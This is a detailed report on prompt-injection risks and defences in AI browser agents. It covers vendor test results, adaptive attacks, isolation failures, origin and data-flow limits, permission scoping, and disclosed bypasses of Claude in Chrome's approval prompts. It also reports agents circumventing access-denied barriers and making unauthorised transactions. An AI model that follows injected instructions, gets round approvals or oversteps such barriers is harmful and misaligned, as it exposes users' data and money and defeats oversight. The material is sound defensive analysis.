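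OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) reports two tests of the company's flagship model. In OpenAI's own test, which uses GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other test came from Gray Swan, a security firm that holds contests in which people attack AI models, and used 1,810 attacks selected from those contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Neither result is specific to browsers. Gray Swan's test covers coding, tool use and computer control, and OpenAI's section on prompt injection gives no separate rate for browsing.

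| Model | Who ran the test, and on what | Attempts | Attacks | Safeguards outside the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, browser, November 2025 | 100 per environment | Adaptive | None | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, browser, November 2025 | 100 per environment | Adaptive | Improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, newer browser test | Not stated | From professional testers | None | 17.6% |
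| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, newer browser test | Not stated | From professional testers | Probes of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, newer browser test | Not stated | From professional testers | None | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, newer browser test | Not stated | From professional testers | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect injection in general | Average per query | Automated attacker | Not stated | 0.21% |
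| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, coding, tools and computer use | 15 per scenario | Selected from contests | Model version with safeguards enabled | 8.5% |

One Astra figure is about forty times the other, and the number of attempts explains only part of the gap. If each attempt succeeded independently 0.21% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 3%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the tests. One plausible cause is that OpenAI both trained and tested Astra with GPT-Red, whereas Gray Swan's attacks came from outside.

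Comparing results across companies is even harder. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results in which attacks given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports 27.0% for Sol on a Gray Swan benchmark, also with 15 attempts, so the attacks or test settings probably differ. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% should not be compared as if they came from the same test.

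Even the ranking of one company's models can change from one test to another. In the results that Schneier quotes, the two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, were easier to attack than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9%. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna did best of the three, at 2.94%. A vendor considering a cheaper model for its browser, where every click requires another call to the model, could reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it consulted.

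Other vendors publish less. VentureBeat compared safety documents available in spring 2026 and found no injection results from Google for Gemini 3. Google does measure attack success for Chrome. Parker writes that automated systems generate hostile sites to attack the agent, and that engineers use the attack success rate to tell whether a change has helped, but he doesn't give the rate. Microsoft likewise describes using spotlighting and Prompt Shields but doesn't give a result for Edge. Perplexity's score for BrowseSafe measures how well a detector classifies pages, not how often attacks succeed against Comet.

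### What happens when the attacker adapts

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts. In Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for 100 would have been above 99%. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios resist nearly every attack while others can be breached within a few attempts, and an attacker who can test different approaches will concentrate on the weaker scenarios.

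The setting also affects how much repeated attempts help an attacker. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, which is closer to what a browser agent does, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

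Besides making more attempts, a real attacker can study a product after its release and design attacks for its defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined a dozen published defences against injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The defences included spotlighting, special training and detectors. In earlier tests, attacks on many of them had success rates close to zero, but those tests usually used fixed lists of attacks. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of the defences most of the time.

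Anthropic's later figures for Opus 4.5 show something similar in a commercial product. In November 2025, the improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. On the newer test, with stronger attacks, the best safeguards from that time cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The comparison isn't exact, since Anthropic also let the model reason at length before acting and changed how it graded the results. But these changes seem unlikely to explain why safeguards that had stopped more than four-fifths of otherwise successful attacks now stopped about one in twenty. The November test had already used an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts, so an adaptive test can still miss attacks that a skilled person would find.

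Later evidence also supports training. When OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an automated attacker that had produced none of the training data. Astra still refused at high rates. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over a conversation and were quite different from those used in training. These results suggest that Astra learned something more general than a list of known prompts. However, jailbreaks come from the user, so the results support the training method more than they support any particular claim about hostile web pages.

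The same caution applies to Opus 5's score of zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the attacks users will meet, the result would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. But attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so no sample of past attacks can set an upper limit on how often future ones will succeed.

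### How much this layer can be trusted to do

Training and detection have the advantage of working on any website without its owner's cooperation, and usually without asking the user to approve anything. They can also help against attacks that break no rule about permitted sites or actions. If a hotel's page steers the agent toward a worse room, for example, a model that recognises the manipulation may refuse to book it.

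The layer has also improved quickly. On the newer browser test, the attack success rate without extra safeguards fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5, and Gray Swan's figure fell by more than two-thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. These drops meaningfully reduce the risk for a user who meets a few hostile pages a year. But newer models do not always improve. Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5 in the results Schneier quotes, at 20.0% against 20.8%, and Opus 5.5 got worse at handling pasted text while it improved or held steady elsewhere. A vendor therefore needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

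The main objection is that nobody can say how badly this layer might fail. OpenAI and Anthropic respond that they can keep finding attacks before attackers do, and that several imperfect layers together are hard to beat. The second argument depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Suppose a model follows 4% of attacks and a detector misses 10%. If the failures are unrelated, only 0.4% of attacks get past both. But if an attacker writes every injection so that the detector misses it, 4% succeed, and possibly more if the attacker also adapts to the model. Layers trained on the same library of attacks may well miss the same ones.

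Schneier thinks that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The evidence supports both claims. Training and detection can make successful attacks rarer, and releasing a browser agent without them would be reckless. But even a published attack success rate of zero does not justify giving an agent access to a bank account if the money is protected only by the model's ability to recognise an attack. When millions of users are repeatedly exposed to attacks, even a very low success rate produces victims.

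### When no attacker is present

A page classifier checks for text written to misdirect the agent. When OpenAI's agent got around the restriction on the Medicare statistics portal, the pages contained no such text, so even a perfect classifier would not have flagged any of them.

OpenAI has tested this kind of behaviour separately. In one test, a model doing office work meets a barrier that it is supposed to respect, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside controls that might have stopped the agent. Still, Astra's 19% is far higher than its 0.21% failure rate against injected instructions.

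Another set of tests gave Astra vague instructions and confusing permissions in email, web browsing, sales software and other workplace applications. Each task could be completed safely. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, or 4.3% when OpenAI gave it written rules on when to ask the user for approval. The rules did not reduce leaks of private data, which occurred in 4.3% of the relevant tests without them and 4.5% with them.

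Training can also reduce overstepping. Resisting injection means giving less weight to what a page tells the agent to do, but an agent that meets an access-denied message needs to give that message more weight. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than its recent models to exceed the limits it has been given. A classifier that compares the agent's next action with the user's request could also catch some of these cases, because it does not need to find an attacker's words on the page.

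## Keeping websites separate from one another

Even a well-trained model sometimes follows an injected instruction, and the damage then depends on which websites the agent can reach. Browsers have kept websites apart for decades, and vendors now want to extend that separation to agents. They use the word "isolation" for three different protections:

- Process separation keeps the software that runs the agent apart from the processes that display web pages, so that an attacker who takes over a page's process cannot give the agent orders.
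- Origin limits restrict which origins the agent may read or act on during a task.
- Data-flow limits stop the agent from writing data it read on one origin into a page on another.

A browser can have process separation, origin limits or data-flow limits without having the other two. The attack on Comet that Brave demonstrated didn't involve taking over a process, so process separation would have made no difference. Origin limits could have kept the agent out of the user's mailbox, and data-flow limits could have stopped it from sending the login code from the mailbox to Reddit.

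### Protecting the agent from a compromised page

An agent needs page content, so the software that runs it has to exchange messages with the processes that display pages. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) examines how two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions handle these messages. One of the extensions has six million users.

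In all nine products, a trusted part of the software takes the user's prompt and queries the model, while separate processes display the pages. The separation failed because the trusted part accepted instructions without checking which process had sent them. Page processes could also get private data that the agent had stored.

An attacker in control of a page's process could make eight of the nine products read content from other websites. WebPilot was the exception because it only summarises pages and so had no risky action to misuse. The attacker could also obtain stored data from all nine products, including, in seven cases, the key that gives the product access to a paid language model. With BrowserOS and two of the extensions, the attacker could also click, type and open pages on other sites. In one test, the researchers obtained the abstract of a paper that a user had uploaded to a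 conference's submission site. In another, they sent a phishing email from the user's Gmail account.

Training the model to resist injected instructions does not help here, because the attacker's order arrives through the channel meant for the user.

The attack requires a flaw in the browser that lets a web page run the attacker's code inside its own process. Lee and colleagues used known flaws in an older version of Chromium. They argue that such flaws are common enough to plan for, because Chrome had at least one every two months, on average, between January 2023 and December 2025. With these agents, one such flaw was enough to reach other websites, whereas in an ordinary browser the attacker usually needs a second flaw of a kind that is much harder to find.

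The study covers only two browsers with published code, and neither is among the main consumer products. Lee and colleagues explain that the same analysis is much harder on closed products. Their results therefore show that developers easily make this mistake, but not that Chrome or Comet contains it.

They propose four guidelines:

1. Check where each prompt came from, and accept prompts only from the panel in which the user types.
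2. Block page processes from reading the agent's storage directly.
3. Give page processes only the data they strictly need. One extension let them read its model key merely to check that the model was available, which the trusted part could have done itself.
4. Protect the user's prompt from being overridden by text on a page.

The first three are ordinary software engineering and seem to take little work compared with retraining a model. Chromium already records which process sent each message, and a compromised page cannot change that record.

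The fourth brings back the problem of indirect injection. Lee and colleagues built a guardrail that keeps page content away from the model that plans the task. A second model then compares each proposed action with the user's prompt, the plan and the earlier actions. In a test on 100 tasks, the guardrail cut the attack success rate from 89% to zero in BrowserOS and from 52% to zero in Nanobrowser, one of the extensions. Nanobrowser's task completion rate hardly changed, but BrowserOS's fell from 20% to 14%. The researchers call this drop modest, although it means BrowserOS completed nearly a third fewer tasks. Each attack aimed only to make the agent open a page, and the researchers had adapted the attacks to the products' existing defences, not to the guardrail.

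After receiving the researchers' report, BrowserOS replaced the component that handles prompts with a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues confirmed that a similar attack still worked. The attack no longer required a flaw in the browser, because an ordinary web page could send prompts to the new server.

### Attacks that need no browser flaw

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes attacks that left the agents' own software intact. The agents' tools for opening pages and making requests reused the browser's cookies. In one demonstration, a hostile document led an agent to fetch the user's name from a service where the user was logged in and leak it. In another, an agent inferred the user's location from personalised search results and leaked it.

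Data can also flow the other way. When a user asked for a summary of a hostile page, one agent silently logged the user into an account the attacker controlled. The user might then have entered private information there, believing the account was their own.

Trail of Bits does not name the products, because their vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. The firm also found that many of these browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches. This delay makes it easier for an attacker to find the flaw that Lee and colleagues assume.

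As a short-term remedy, the firm recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies. This would prevent most of the thefts described in the post, but, as with a remote browser, the user would have to log in again before the agent could use their accounts.

### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Google's design for Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets, is meant to keep the user's logins available while limiting where the agent can use them. Parker describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read content from the read-only origins, and it may also click and type on the read-writable origins.

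In the earlier example of the recipe and the supermarket basket, the model that plans the task proposes which origins to use. A separate component, called a gating function, decides whether each one is relevant. It could put the recipe site in the read-only set and the supermarket in the read-writable set. The user's mailbox and bank would be in neither set.

The gating function receives no web page content, so instructions on a page cannot mislead it directly. If a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open the mailbox, the planning model may follow it and propose the mailbox's origin, but the gating function still compares that proposal with the task.

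The limits also apply within a page. Many pages contain iframes, which display content from another address, such as an advertisement. If a frame's origin is not in the readable set, Chrome does not send the frame's content to the model, even though the user can see it. This protects the agent from instructions in the frame and prevents a misdirected agent from reading private data there.

A second model checks that a new origin is relevant to the task before the agent opens a page there, whether the agent chose the page or another page tried to send it there. The user can share other open pages with the agent, but this does not let it add further origins without approval.

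Addresses need their own rule because a website receives the whole address in a request, including any data the model has put into it. Chrome therefore uses a deterministic safeguard that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. A looser rule that approved only certain host names would probably not be enough, since Trail of Bits extracted data through requests involving well-known services, including a search engine.

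The browser's code enforces Origin Sets whatever the planning model outputs. But a model decides what goes into the sets, at least when the agent opens a new site, and it can be wrong. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, note that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well this holds up against malicious input. An attacker may not need the bank's site if another site that looks relevant to the task is enough. A user who asks the agent to deal with an invoice, for example, gives it a plausible reason to open both the mailbox and the bank.

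### What Chrome now enforces

Google announced the design in December 2025, having first built a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. It has since repeated the general claim in *Future Mode Part 2*, where Berschadski (2026) wrote in August that Chrome limits an agent to origins strictly relevant to its immediate task. He did not mention a separate read-only set.

In a settings file from Chromium (2025), the open-source code beneath Chrome, checks on the agent's movement between origins are on by default, as is a prompt before the agent opens a sensitive site. However, the setting that makes Chrome confirm each move to a new origin is off by default. According to comments in the code, this confirmation can come from the user or from a request to a server, and there is also a trial mode, off by default, in which Chrome requests a decision from the server but records it without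 acting on it.

The file also has an option to hide frames from other sites in the screenshots the model receives. The option is part of a screenshot feature that is off by default.

These defaults may not match what a given user's browser does, because Google can change such settings remotely and the file is an undated copy. This evidence suggests that Chrome checks where the agent goes and treats sensitive sites more cautiously. Neither Berschadski nor the code shows that the full design, with its separate read-only set, has reached users. Google could resolve this by publishing which parts are active in the current release.

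### Tests of seven browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. They built simple websites on two domains and asked each agent to summarise pages, answer questions about them and type into them. The table gives their main results. For ChatGPT Atlas, which had a basic mode and an Agent Mode, it shows the Agent Mode results.

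| Product, early 2026 | Read frames from another site | Read tabs from another site | Typed into a page when asked | Used earlier chats from other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, with auto browse | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |
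| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four products met the conditions for theft between websites, because each could read a frame from another site and type into a page. If an injected instruction worked, the agent could copy private content from one site into a form on another.

The researchers completed the theft only on Atlas. In one version, a page stole content from a frame inside it, and in the other, a frame stole content from the page around it. The second version is more worrying because most sites with private content no longer let other sites embed them, but their pages may well display third-party advertisements.

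On Chrome, Claude and Comet, the models refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple injected instructions. The researchers had not tried to write sophisticated ones, so the refusals are weak evidence of how the models would handle a determined attacker. They do show that the separation between sites depended on the model's resistance to injection, since nothing else kept a frame's content from reaching another site's form.

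Claude for Chrome could also run its own scripts in any page, including inside frames from other sites, which none of the other agents did. Claude and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords the user had typed, even though the page displayed them as dots.

The Chrome results conflict with the design Parker had described two months earlier, in which the model would not see unrelated frames. They fit the simpler version Google had released, because it had no separate list of readable origins. Chrome may also have treated the frame as relevant because the user asked about the whole page.

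The results for Edge are more seriously out of date. When tested, Copilot could read every open tab without asking but could not type into any of them. Microsoft has since released an agent that acts with the user's own sign-ins, so Edge's good result does not apply to that agent. Atlas no longer exists.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner notified all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers did not have a complete injection attack, but that objection misses their question, which was what an injection could reach once it had succeeded. Anthropic did not reply. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, and according to the University of Washington it declined the report. Firefox's response is unclear because the researchers' project page lists it both as having declined and as not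 having replied.

Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the research. Kohlbrenner concluded that "browser agents aren't ready for the public". The paper recommends avoiding them for now, while the project page advises caution.

### Memory that mixes websites

Several of these products also keep conversation histories, which can carry information from one site to another long after the user has closed the page. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional person called Alice liked. Comet listed seven, gathered from earlier conversations and pages on different sites. Atlas and Chrome also drew on earlier chats, and Atlas sometimes mixed up which tab information had come from.

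An attacker could exploit an agent's history without injecting instructions. Suppose a user visits a fake bank site that shows a false telephone number. The agent may recognise the site as fake at the time. But when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent may retrieve the false one from its history, with no record of where it came from.

Roesner thinks the mixing probably happens when agents revise and compress their memories. The same process could help injected instructions survive. An agent might refuse an instruction on a Reddit page but follow it later, once the text is in its memory and no longer marked as coming from Reddit.

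Memory is also a problem for origin limits. A browser can keep the agent away from the user's mailbox during a task, but this does little if the agent's memory already contains a summary of the mailbox. Data can also come from outside the web. According to Google, Gemini Spark, an assistant that can use auto browse in desktop Chrome, draws on connected apps, earlier chats and sites where the user is logged in. Parker writes that Chrome also classifies calls to such tools as reading or writing and checks that they suit the task. To apply origin limits to memory, the agent would need to store each item's origin with the item and keep it through every summary.

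### Measuring leaks between websites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed what agents could reach, but not how often they leaked data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built a test set, SOPBench, to measure this. In each run, the agent first completes a task on a page that contains private information, such as a bank account or a pharmacy order. The user then gives it an ordinary task on a page from another origin, such as replying to a post. The second page contains an attacker's instruction to reveal the private information from the first.

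The test set combines ten kinds of private page with five destinations: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations with invented data, so no real information could escape. A run counts as a leak only if the agent's text exactly matches the information the attacker wanted, so a partial leak counts as a success for the defence.

The researchers could automate the open-source browsers, so they ran each of the 50 combinations 100 times. They had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand and ran each combination only three times. Three runs are weak evidence about a single combination, because an attack that works half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight. The totals across all the combinations are more informative.

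| Product and model | Leaks in all 150 runs | Leaks to Google Forms, 30 runs | Leaks to the other four sites, 120 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas with GPT-5.5 | 99 (66%) | 29 (97%) | 70 (58%) |
| Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (67%) | 30 (100%) | 70 (58%) |
| Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 (61%) | 28 (93%) | 64 (53%) |

Forms were by far the worst destination, probably in part because they normally ask for personal details, so an instruction to enter them does not look out of place. The attacker in these tests could also control everything on the form, but could only add a post or comment on Reddit.

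These rates are much higher than those Anthropic and OpenAI report for their newest models, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and SOPBench used older models. The researchers used only handwritten instructions on Comet and Atlas, so better attacks could have raised those rates. On BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, they also tried instructions that an automated attacker had refined over many attempts. Handwritten instructions caused leaks to Reddit in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on the private page, and the refined ones did so in 31% to 73%.

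Wang and colleagues also used BrowserOS to test whether information could leak without an attacker. They embedded a private page as a frame inside a page from another origin. The user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box on it. The agent copied private information from the frame into the box in every run with all three models tested.

That figure needs care because the agent did more or less what the user had asked, though a person would probably have realised that the contents of an inbox did not belong in a public comment. The arrangement should also be rare, since most private pages cannot be embedded in this way. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no injected instruction, the researchers saw no leaks. BrowserOS carried private data to an unrelated site only when an attacker asked for the data or when the browser presented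 two origins to the model as a single page.

### Labelling data by its origin

The same researchers built a defence, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. It follows data through the agent's work in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the content with a label giving the page's origin.
2. When the model produces something new from that content, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard gives the result the labels of everything that went into it.
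3. When the agent is about to write text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs from that origin, SOPGuard stops the action and shows a prompt that names the origins. The user can approve or deny the transfer.

For example, the user might ask the agent to send a friend the delivery details of an order. The details keep the shop's label when the model includes them in a message, so SOPGuard asks the user for permission when the agent tries to type the message on Discord. It asks instead of blocking the transfer because the user may well want it.

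In step 2, the difficult one, SOPGuard has the model identify which earlier items it used to write each new text. Giving every new text the labels of everything the agent has read would be safe, but after the agent had visited a few sites, almost anything it typed would trigger a prompt. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the labels were close to correct. Both models averaged at least 0.955 for overlap between the predicted and true sets of labels, where 1 is a perfect match, with data from up to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse.

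SOPGuard reduced the rate of violations in the benchmark to 0.00, both with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the researchers found no significant loss in task completion on four sets of tests. SOPGuard's extra calls to the model also cost money.

Wang and colleagues do not count a transfer as a violation if the user has approved it. The result of zero violations therefore shows that SOPGuard caught the forbidden transfers in the test, not that users would have refused them. Each prompt also gives the user another approval request to read.

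SOPGuard is also only partly deterministic. It compares labels by a fixed rule, but the agent's own model supplies some of those labels after reading the attacker's text. An attacker can try to make the model label stolen data as coming from the destination page. The researchers tested such adaptive attacks on 100 cases. Handwritten attacks made almost no difference to the violation rate, while automated ones raised it slightly and needed many more attempts. The researchers accept that stronger attacks may exist. Chrome's gating function has an advantage here because it does not read web pages, but it also has less information for judging a request.

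Wang and colleagues compared their approach with detectors that look for hostile pages. Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the hostile pages, depending on the site, although it had done much better on Perplexity's own benchmark. Another detector, WebSentinel, missed almost none but wrongly flagged up to 44% of harmless pages. Detectors also cannot help with the embedded frame, because it contains no attack to detect.

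Google also sells businesses a different kind of limit on data flow, Chrome Enterprise Premium. Berschadski writes that it applies a company's data-loss rules to agents as well as employees, so an agent may not export data that its employee may not export. These rules depend on what the data is and who may handle it, so they can cover a transfer that a rule about origins would allow. He gives no test results.

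### A price comparison across several sites

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three online shops for a particular washing machine and put the cheapest offer in a basket.

Origin limits suit this task fairly well. The agent can read the three shops and nothing else, so a hostile shop cannot send it to the user's bank. But the agent probably needs to type in each shop's search box, which would put all three shops in the read-writable set. If the user is logged in to them, injected text on one shop's page could still lead the agent to copy the user's address from another. The hostile shop could also lie about its rivals' prices.

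SOPGuard would catch the copied address. It would not interrupt the agent for typing the product's name if the name came from the user's request, because text from the user carries no website label. But if the agent read the exact model number at the first shop and typed it into the second shop's search box, the user would see a prompt naming the same two origins as the prompt for a stolen address. The user would need to see the text the agent was about to send to tell the two prompts apart.

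Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule as a long-term remedy. After loading a page from one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If its context contains content from several origins, it may send no requests at all, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output. This rule would have prevented the theft from Comet's user, but it would also keep the agent from going beyond the first shop in the price comparison.

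A browser could avoid this by using a separate agent for each shop. This follows Roesner and Kohlbrenner's suggestion that developers isolate agents by origin. Each agent would see one shop and return only a price. A hostile shop could still supply a false price, but a number cannot carry an instruction or a home address. This is harder when the user wants to compare reviews or delivery terms, because the agents would have to return text.

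### A leak within one site

The rules about origins have a larger gap. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a direct message containing hostile instructions. When the user asked the agent to summarize their Instagram page or latest message, the agent followed those instructions and collected contacts' names or extracts from other messages. It could then send them to the attacker through an outside address or, if it had a tool for using the page, through Instagram's own chat.

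Origin limits could block the outside address but not the chat, because the hostile message, the private messages and the reply box all belong to the same origin. SOPGuard would compare Instagram's label with Instagram's origin and find no difference. Process separation does not apply either, because the attacker has not taken over any process.

The same is true of any site that shows one user's text to another. Trail of Bits lists Slack, LinkedIn, GitHub and Wikipedia among its examples. In webmail, a message from a stranger has the same origin as a message from the user's doctor. Browsers have been able to leave this problem to websites because a site can remove scripts from what its users post, but a site cannot remove instructions to an agent written in ordinary language without also removing much of what people want to say.

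A finer rule would have to be based on who wrote each message and who may read it, and a web address does not contain that information.

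## Limiting what the agent is permitted to do

An agent that stays on the right website can still do anything the user can do there. Suppose a user asks the agent to find the date of a dentist's appointment in their webmail. The agent needs to search the mailbox and open one message. But the same session also lets it send messages, empty the mailbox, or create a rule that forwards all future mail to a stranger.

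Permission scoping means giving an agent only the authority that its task needs. A browser can limit that authority along four dimensions:

- which sites the agent may open (here, only the webmail);
- which kinds of action it may take there (searching and reading, but not sending or deleting);
- which passwords, payment cards and files it may use (none);
- how long the permission lasts (until it has found the date).

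An agent that works through a site's ordinary pages gets all the access the user's session provides, so permission to use the site does not settle which actions the agent may take. Many services do offer narrower access to other software, for example by letting a calendar app read mail but not send it.

Time limits also give incomplete protection, because the effects of an action can last after the permission expires. An agent with two minutes of access to a mailbox can create a forwarding rule that runs for years.

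### Site grants in Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's extension can prompt the user for permission site by site. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the user can allow a single action, always allow actions on the site, or decline. "Always allow" lasts until the user revokes it, but Claude still prompts the user before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

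How often Claude asks also depends on which of three modes the user has chosen:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks before it acts. In the older version of the side panel, it first proposes a plan that names the websites it wants to use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks again only for sensitive steps or further sites.
- In "Automatically approve", Claude reviews each of its own actions for safety and blocks those it judges unsafe. It then looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking at every step.
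- In "Skip all approvals", Claude does not pause, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

The newer side panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, defaults to "Automatically approve". In the spring, the extension asked before acting by default. The default safeguard is therefore now a model's judgement, which is probabilistic, rather than the user's approval. Anthropic advises users to watch closely or consider returning to manual approval for work that involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. Although this advice is sensible, defaults are meant for users who won't follow it.

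Anthropic also lists actions that Claude may not take in any mode, including making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting messages and modifying system files. The list is useful because it rules out several of the worst losses. But it also includes "completing instructions from emails or web content", which no simple rule in code could enforce, because a page's instructions may be part of the user's task. The guide does not separate the prohibitions that code enforces from those that rely on Claude's training, which an injection could overcome.

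The guide also seems inconsistent about approvals. It lists granting authorisations among the actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode, yet it describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask. Users can't tell whether Claude would grant an authorisation without their knowledge.

Some limits apply to whole categories of site. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, adult sites and known pirated content are restricted, and Claude asks before opening a financial site. Anthropic acknowledges that its categories probably miss some sites. Administrators of company accounts can also set a blocklist or an allowlist, which confines Claude to the listed sites. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it. An allowlist is safer than a blocklist because it also excludes hostile sites that nobody has identified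 yet, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do on the sites it includes.

### Logins, passwords and files

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, it let users run the agent signed out of websites. Websites then treated the agent as an ordinary visitor, so it could not read the user's private pages or act in the user's name. This limit holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the browser keeps the user's cookies away from the agent, and it does not depend on websites' cooperation. A hostile page could still show the agent a false price or get it to reveal something the user had typed into the request.

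A signed-out agent cannot look for the dentist's appointment, but it can compare washing machine prices. A vendor could therefore have the agent start every task signed out and ask the user for a login only when the task reaches a page that needs one.

Chrome limits its agent's use of passwords. Parker writes in Google's description of the design that the model has no direct access to passwords stored in Google's password manager, and that Chrome asks the user before signing in with one. The browser fills in the password itself, so a misdirected agent never receives it and cannot copy it into a comment box.

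This rule protects the password more than the account, because the agent needs no password to act if the user is already signed in. It also covers only stored passwords, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude and Atlas could read passwords the user had typed into a page. One-time login codes are harder to withhold because they arrive as ordinary text in an email, and Comet's agent read one this way in Brave's demonstration.

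Access to files on the user's computer needs a separate permission. OpenAI gave the Atlas agent no access to the computer's file system at launch. According to AI Central, a disclosure in November 2025 showed that an interface in Perplexity's Comet browser gave system-level access to the user's computer without explicit permission. Perplexity disabled the interface without an announcement. Limits on file system access don't protect files in a cloud drive, because the browser treats the drive as another website where the user is signed in.

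### The Claude in Chrome disclosure

A permission system also has to verify who gives instructions and who approves them. On April 27, 2026, LayerX told Anthropic that Claude in Chrome did neither reliably, because another extension could pass instructions to Claude as if they came from the user. In LayerX's tests, Claude shared a private file, took source code from a private repository, and emailed a summary of the user's last five messages to an outside address. LayerX also reported that the extension did not firmly tie each approval to a particular action, so software could give consent in the user's place.

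Anthropic released a new version on May 6 that added approval prompts for privileged actions. LayerX bypassed them by switching the extension to the mode that acts without asking, which it could do without the user's knowledge. It is unclear how soon after the release LayerX did this. AI Central reports three hours and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports within a day, but LayerX itself wrote only "shortly after release".

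Anthropic's position is known mainly from replies that the researchers quote. On April 28, it told LayerX that the report duplicated an earlier one and that an upcoming release would remove the faulty part of the extension. According to LayerX, the release kept that part and added the prompts. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

Anthropic then limited other extensions to triggering nine fixed tasks, where before they could give any instruction, The Hacker News (2026) reported in July. This was a real improvement, but three of the nine tasks read the user's mail, calendar, and latest document with its comments. Manifold Security, another security firm, found that an extension able to run code on Anthropic's website could still start them. The user had to approve the task if the agent was in the mode that asks first, but otherwise it ran without the user seeing it.

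Manifold reported this on May 21. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem, which "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News examined the code of the July 7 version, found the flaw still there, and had seen no public response from Anthropic by July 14. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the bug LayerX found as closed, but The Hacker News's account is stronger for July because it is based on the code. Anthropic may have fixed the remaining problem since.

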